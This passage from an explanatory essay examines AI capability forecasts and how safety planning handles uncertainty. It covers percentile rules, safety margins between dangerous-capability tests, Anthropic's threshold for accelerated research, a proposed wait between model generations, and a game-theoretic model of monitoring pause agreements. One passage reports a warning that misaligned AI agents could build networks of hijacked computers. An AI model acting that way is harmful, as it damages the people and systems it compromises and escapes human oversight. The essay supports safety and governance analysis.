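These forecasts can't be scored soon. Both groups gave at least a 99.65% chance of no catastrophe by 2030, so reaching 2030 without one would be little evidence for either group over the other. For later dates, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The experts who were best at this put the risk by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. But there were only five of them, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events decades away.

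### Which way the misses lean

The next table sorts the capability forecasts by the direction of the miss and its main cause.

| Forecast | Miss | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's time horizon for the end of 2026 | Probably too low | Rate |
| Greenblatt's pace for 2025 | Slightly too high | Rate |
| Greenblatt's pace for 2026 | Too low | Rate |
| Greenblatt's horizon on easily checked tasks | Too low | Measure |
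| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench in mid-2025 | Too high | Rate |
| *AI 2027*, AI's help with research in 2025 | Too high | Starting level |
| Panel, revenue for 2025 | Too low | Rate and starting level |
| METR's trend applied to work at OpenAI | Too high | Measure |

Four forecasts were too low and four were too high, so the misses show no overall bias. Within 2026, however, the forecasts of pace were too low, as expected if forecasters gave weight to a long-run rate while growth was speeding up. Forecasts of revenue and of easily checked work also tended to be too low, while forecasts that benchmark progress would carry over to ordinary research were too high.

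These eight tests are not independent. Most depend on METR's measurements, and all cover the same two years at a few companies. The forecasters also know and influence one another. The AI Futures Project helped analyse the results of the panel in which Cotra came third, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Greenblatt's estimate of how quickly AI's help with coding is growing. The misses about the pace in 2026 are best counted as one event, a speed-up that most of the forecasters did not expect.

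Longer records are rare and provide little evidence about rates. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. Two years later, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to call. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, which no growth rate would have settled.

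## Is it worse to assume too low a rate or too high?

Past forecasts of AI capability have missed in both directions, but the people who rely on a forecast often lose more from one kind of miss than from the other. Someone who expects a 40-minute drive to the airport might reasonably allow 70 minutes, because missing the flight is worse than waiting half an hour. Similarly, a safety team can prepare for faster progress than it thinks likely without having a biased forecast. Its forecasts would be biased if, as stated, they kept missing in the same direction.

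### Planning for a percentile

Suppose each unit by which reality exceeds the plan costs u, and each unit by which the plan exceeds reality costs o. Let F(q) be the probability that reality falls below the plan q. Raising the plan by one small unit costs an extra o if reality falls below it and saves u if reality lies above it. The best plan balances these, so o·F(q) = u·(1 − F(q)), which gives

F(q) = u/(u + o)

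If a shortfall costs four times as much as an excess, the planner should prepare for the 80th percentile of the forecast. If the two cost the same, the planner should prepare for the median.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year had a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. A team that accepts this forecast should prepare for 40-hour tasks if it loses four times as much from each hour its safeguards fall short as from each hour of unneeded protection, and for 15-hour tasks if that ratio is reversed.

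The economist Clive Granger showed in 1969 that when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, the best number to act on can be above or below the central forecast. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold showed in 1997 that this offset depends on how uncertain the forecast is. On a bell curve, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the distance between them. Because a forecast for 2030 is less certain than one for next year, a plan for 2030 should be further from the central forecast, even if errors do the same harm.

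The rule requires a unit in which both losses grow linearly with the error. Suppose the loss is 4 for each hour of shortfall and 1 for each hour of excess, and the plan is for 24-hour tasks. If the true horizon is one doubling longer, the shortfall is 24 hours and the loss is 96. If it is one doubling shorter, the excess is 12 hours and the loss is 12. Measuring the error in doublings would therefore give a ratio of 8 to 1, and someone using it would plan for the 89th percentile instead of the 80th. Working in dates also reverses the percentile, because the 80th percentile of the growth rate is the 20th percentile of the arrival date.

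A disaster may do the same damage whether AI outgrows the safeguards by a little or a lot, so the loss doesn't rise steadily with the gap, however the gap is measured. In that case, the planner should keep adding protection as long as each addition lowers the expected loss by more than it costs.

Forecasters and planners can also both add a safety margin for the same uncertainty. If Cotra had reported 40 hours to be on the safe side, a planner who treated that as a median with the same relative spread would have prepared for 67 hours. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are already biased upward in this way. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while overstating a tiny risk adds almost no penalty. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates therefore does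 best by reporting a figure towards the top of it. The high figure is not much of a distortion, because someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report 0.5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected losses.

### A margin that runs out

Suppose a company tests its AI every six months for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and measures that ability with a time horizon. Because the ability keeps growing between tests, the company adds safeguards as soon as a test shows the AI is within a set factor of the danger level, called the safety margin. If the company assumes the time horizon doubles every seven months, it expects growth of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8-fold, between tests and sets the margin at 1.8.

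If the true doubling time is 4.3 months, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, growth over the six months between tests is 2^(6/4.3), or 2.6-fold. An AI that is just outside the margin at one test reaches the danger level 3.7 months later. It then spends 2.3 months above that level without the safeguards, reaching 1.45 times the danger level by the next test.

A margin of M lasts T × log₂ M, where T is the doubling time.

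| Doubling time | Growth in six months | A 1.8-fold margin lasts | A fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 6.0 months | 14.0 months |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 3.7 months | 8.6 months |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4.1-fold | 2.5 months | 5.8 months |

At the fastest of these rates, even a fourfold margin runs out just before the next test.

Assuming too high a rate also does harm. A company that sets a 2.6-fold margin when the doubling time is seven months adds its safeguards up to 3.8 months earlier than it needed to. Users lose some features for that time, or engineers do work that could have waited.

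The percentile rule would not have given a careful planner enough margin in March 2025. In Kwa and colleagues' estimate, the 80th percentile of the growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of about 191 days and a margin of 1.9. Even the fast end of their 95% interval, 166 days, gives a margin of only 2.1, well short of 2.6. The interval was too narrow because it left out drift, and choosing a rate near one end of such an interval doesn't help much.

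The margin must also cover the time the company needs to run the tests and act on them. If that takes two months and the doubling time is 4.3 months, the margin must be 3.6. Some real schedules have gaps as long as the one in the example. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic plans an overall risk report every three to six months. At METR's rate since 2023, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between reports.

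### Late safeguards and early rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that acting late is the worse mistake. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wrote in a September 2026 essay that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). He also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned AI agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

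As part of his argument, he contrasts AI's "lightning pace" with legislation, which "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). If a law takes two years to pass, the time horizon grows about 11-fold over that period if it doubles every seven months and about 48-fold if it doubles every 4.3 months. If the faster rate held, a legislature that had assumed the slower one would pass a law for AI systems that had long since been replaced.

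Some errors also can't be undone. A company can relax a safeguard it added too early, but it can't reverse a catastrophe or take back a model that thieves have copied.

Early rules also have drawbacks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports his prediction that AI models would queue for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, pulled ahead. Fortune replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors, and that nobody would check the officials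 in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the evidence behind strict rules. If officials believe a catastrophe killing billions has a 1% chance, a calculation of expected costs justifies multiplying spending on AI safety many times over, or even stopping AI development. If the true figure is 0.01%, they have overstated the benefit of those measures a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state must justify limits on people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. The two also hold that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

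A reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if the forecasts are too weak to justify restrictions, they are also too weak to show that restrictions are unnecessary, so governments should check that their policies would still be adequate if the risk is high. This is a fair reply to their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. It doesn't answer their point about justification, which concerns what a government may impose on people rather than what is true. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for less proof when a policy places little burden on people.

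False alarms are another drawback, and the percentile rule produces them by design. A planner who always prepares for the 80th percentile will prepare too much about four times in five. Suppose an official thinks a group that issues warnings is equally likely to be careful, with one in ten of its warnings proving false, or careless, with half proving false. After one false alarm, the official should put the chance that the group is careful at only one in six. A group that leans towards caution can protect its reputation by publishing its median forecast next to its plan, so that people can tell the precaution from the prediction.

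Both sides appeal to losses that can't be undone. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Which error is worse, and by how much, therefore depends on the measure under discussion. Extra testing does little harm if progress turns out to be slow, so it makes sense to plan it for a high percentile of forecast progress. A ban does much more harm if progress is slow, which justifies planning for a lower percentile.

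In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but warns that mature research on AI risk could take decades. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, as they do with their products. Premature rules do less harm if they are easy to revise. If this halved the harm from assuming too high a rate, the ratio of harm from too low a rate to harm from too high a rate would double, for example from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1.

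### A threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic has written a growth rate into its own safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that automates research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second route has several conditions:

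- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress in overall capability.
- The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

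Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a year, because growth compounds. Reaching it commits Anthropic to goals such as research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, thorough logs of its AI development and a risk report reviewed by an outside expert. Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

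If the rate doubles overnight, a line fitted to the past year of scores takes a full year to show the doubling. A company that expects the doubling can make its decision earlier, but only if its forecast allows the rate to change. A constant-rate forecast sets next year's rate equal to this year's, so it can't predict a doubling that the company hasn't already observed.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR analysed the company's private numbers and got 1.97, Luisa Rodriguez explained in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure. In November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the AI self-improvement threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*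 reports that the company had not found that any current model met the threshold, and that it admitted it had sometimes been slow to notice an acceleration. According to thezvi, Cotra thought the threshold already looked crossed.

Under the percentile rule, a yes-or-no decision like this one calls for action when the probability of being over the threshold exceeds o/(u + o). If missing a real acceleration (u) is four times as bad as a false alarm (o), that is 20%. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. Anthropic should then act as if the threshold has been crossed, even though the best estimate is below it.

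According to Rodriguez, Ord reads the same scores differently, attributing part of the rise to a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Mythos, which leaves a speed-up of only 1.4. With an equally wide interval, the chance that the speed-up is above 2 drops below 5%, so waiting is the right choice under the rule. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Outsiders can't judge this reply without the redacted evidence. For them, the choice between Ord's reading and METR's matters more than the cost ratio.

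Earlier in the year, METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example by writing code and running and analysing experiments while people chose the direction. Models had already mastered most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

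The lowest answer the survey offered on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was 49%, so the survey couldn't support a decision that depends on whether the chance is above 20%. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who first gave a higher answer. METR's review of the original report also found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR asked Anthropic to report indicators that change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

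### A wait between generations

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, and that a regulator be able to extend the wait. He compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

A fixed wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. The table shows the speed of progress with the wait as a share of the speed without it. It assumes that every generation of models brings the same gain and that all research stops during the wait.

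| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 1 week | 33% | 10% | 7% |

Setting such a rule doesn't require a forecast of the growth rate, because the wait automatically becomes a tighter constraint if AI starts to improve faster. The rule also sets a minimum time for each generation, which by Ord's argument rules out growth to infinity at a finite date. The real slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, since people and older models would keep working.

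Rivals who don't wait complicate this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and tests a rule much like Amodei's, under which researchers may use only models from some months earlier. If only the leader's own AI is counted, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. If the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most when AI is most capable and dangerous, and the follower catches up. The increase depends on assuming that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes developing its AI. If each country's danger continues until its own development is complete, the rule lowers the worldwide chance slightly, from 99% to 97%. All of these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

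To deal with rivals, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models against theft. Others think his proposals are too weak. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants a permanent ban on AI that people can't control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the required risk reports and outside testing but doubts that they would be effective, because a company could follow the letter of the rules while evading their purpose.

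### Agreements that wear out

Gan's main result is about agreements to pause. Suppose two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the later the lagging country secretly resumes work, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up.

In the model, the follower makes 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. Those gains shrink as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its six-month lag. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. An agreement that relies on detecting cheating within a year is therefore safe at the start but not later. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, it has already overtaken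 the leader.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. If inspectors make m findings a month on average, they catch a cheat within a window of w months with probability

1 − e^(−m·w)

In the example, a country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating unnoticed and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating has no advantage over cooperating when the monitoring rate m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w, where w is the length of the window. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating, which limits m to 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months long, which it is until month 18.9.

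| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Countries need 2 months to restart their own programmes | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |

For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China that would last five years.

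Underestimating the growth of computing power does more harm here than overestimating it. If negotiators assume a doubling every six months and the true figure is three, the agreement loses its support eight months before they expect. If they assume three months and the true figure is six, they meet to renew it eight months too early, which means an extra round of talks. This is a strong case for assuming fast growth, at least when setting a review date.

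The dates are not very reliable. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence, and the model assumes that a pause wouldn't affect the growth of computing power, although a long one might discourage companies from buying chips. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the window shrank in every version of the model that had one to begin with.

### Fixed dates and triggers

A rule can take effect on a fixed date or when a measurement reaches a set level. Karnofsky's article discusses the second approach as "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its AI reaches a stated capability.

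Forecast errors can delay safeguards that are scheduled for a date, and measurement errors can delay safeguards that are triggered by a test result. Suppose a government expects a dangerous capability in 36 months, based on a doubling time of seven months, and schedules its safeguards for that date. If the doubling time is really 4.3 months, the capability arrives after 22 months and the safeguards come 14 months late. If the government uses a trigger instead, and the test understates the AI's time horizon by a factor of two, the trigger fires 4.3 months late, however far away the danger was when the government set it. With these numbers, the trigger is the better choice for any capability forecast to be more than about 11 months away.

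Setting a trigger also requires assuming a growth rate if the safeguards take time to build. If they take a year, the trigger has to fire a year before the danger. At a seven-month doubling time, that means setting it at about 30% of the dangerous level. If the true doubling time is 4.3 months, the same trigger gives only 7.4 months of warning, so the safeguards are almost five months late. This is still far better than 14 months, but only a lower trigger or faster preparation can eliminate the delay.

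A trigger also fails when the test it depends on stops working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. METR has the same difficulty measuring horizons above 16 hours. A saturated test can't show that an AI is below a threshold, so a cautious rule would treat saturation as if the AI had reached the threshold. Such a rule would also give companies a reason to pay for harder tests.

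Some rules combine a date with a measurement. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, Freedom Bunker reports, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Amodei's proposed wait also has a fixed minimum that a regulator can lengthen. The company in the six-month example could run its full tests twice a year and whenever a cheaper benchmark shows that ability has grown 1.5-fold since the last round. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would test after 2.5 months, more than a month before the 1.8-fold margin ran out.

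The two countries in Gan's agreement could likewise schedule reviews by installed computing power instead of by month, since inspectors would count chips anyway. In the model, the agreement lasts 18.9 months if computing power doubles every six months and 10.9 months if it doubles every three. Measured in doublings, that is 3.2 and 3.6. A review after three doublings would therefore come before the agreement ended in both cases, without anyone having to forecast how fast the chips arrive.
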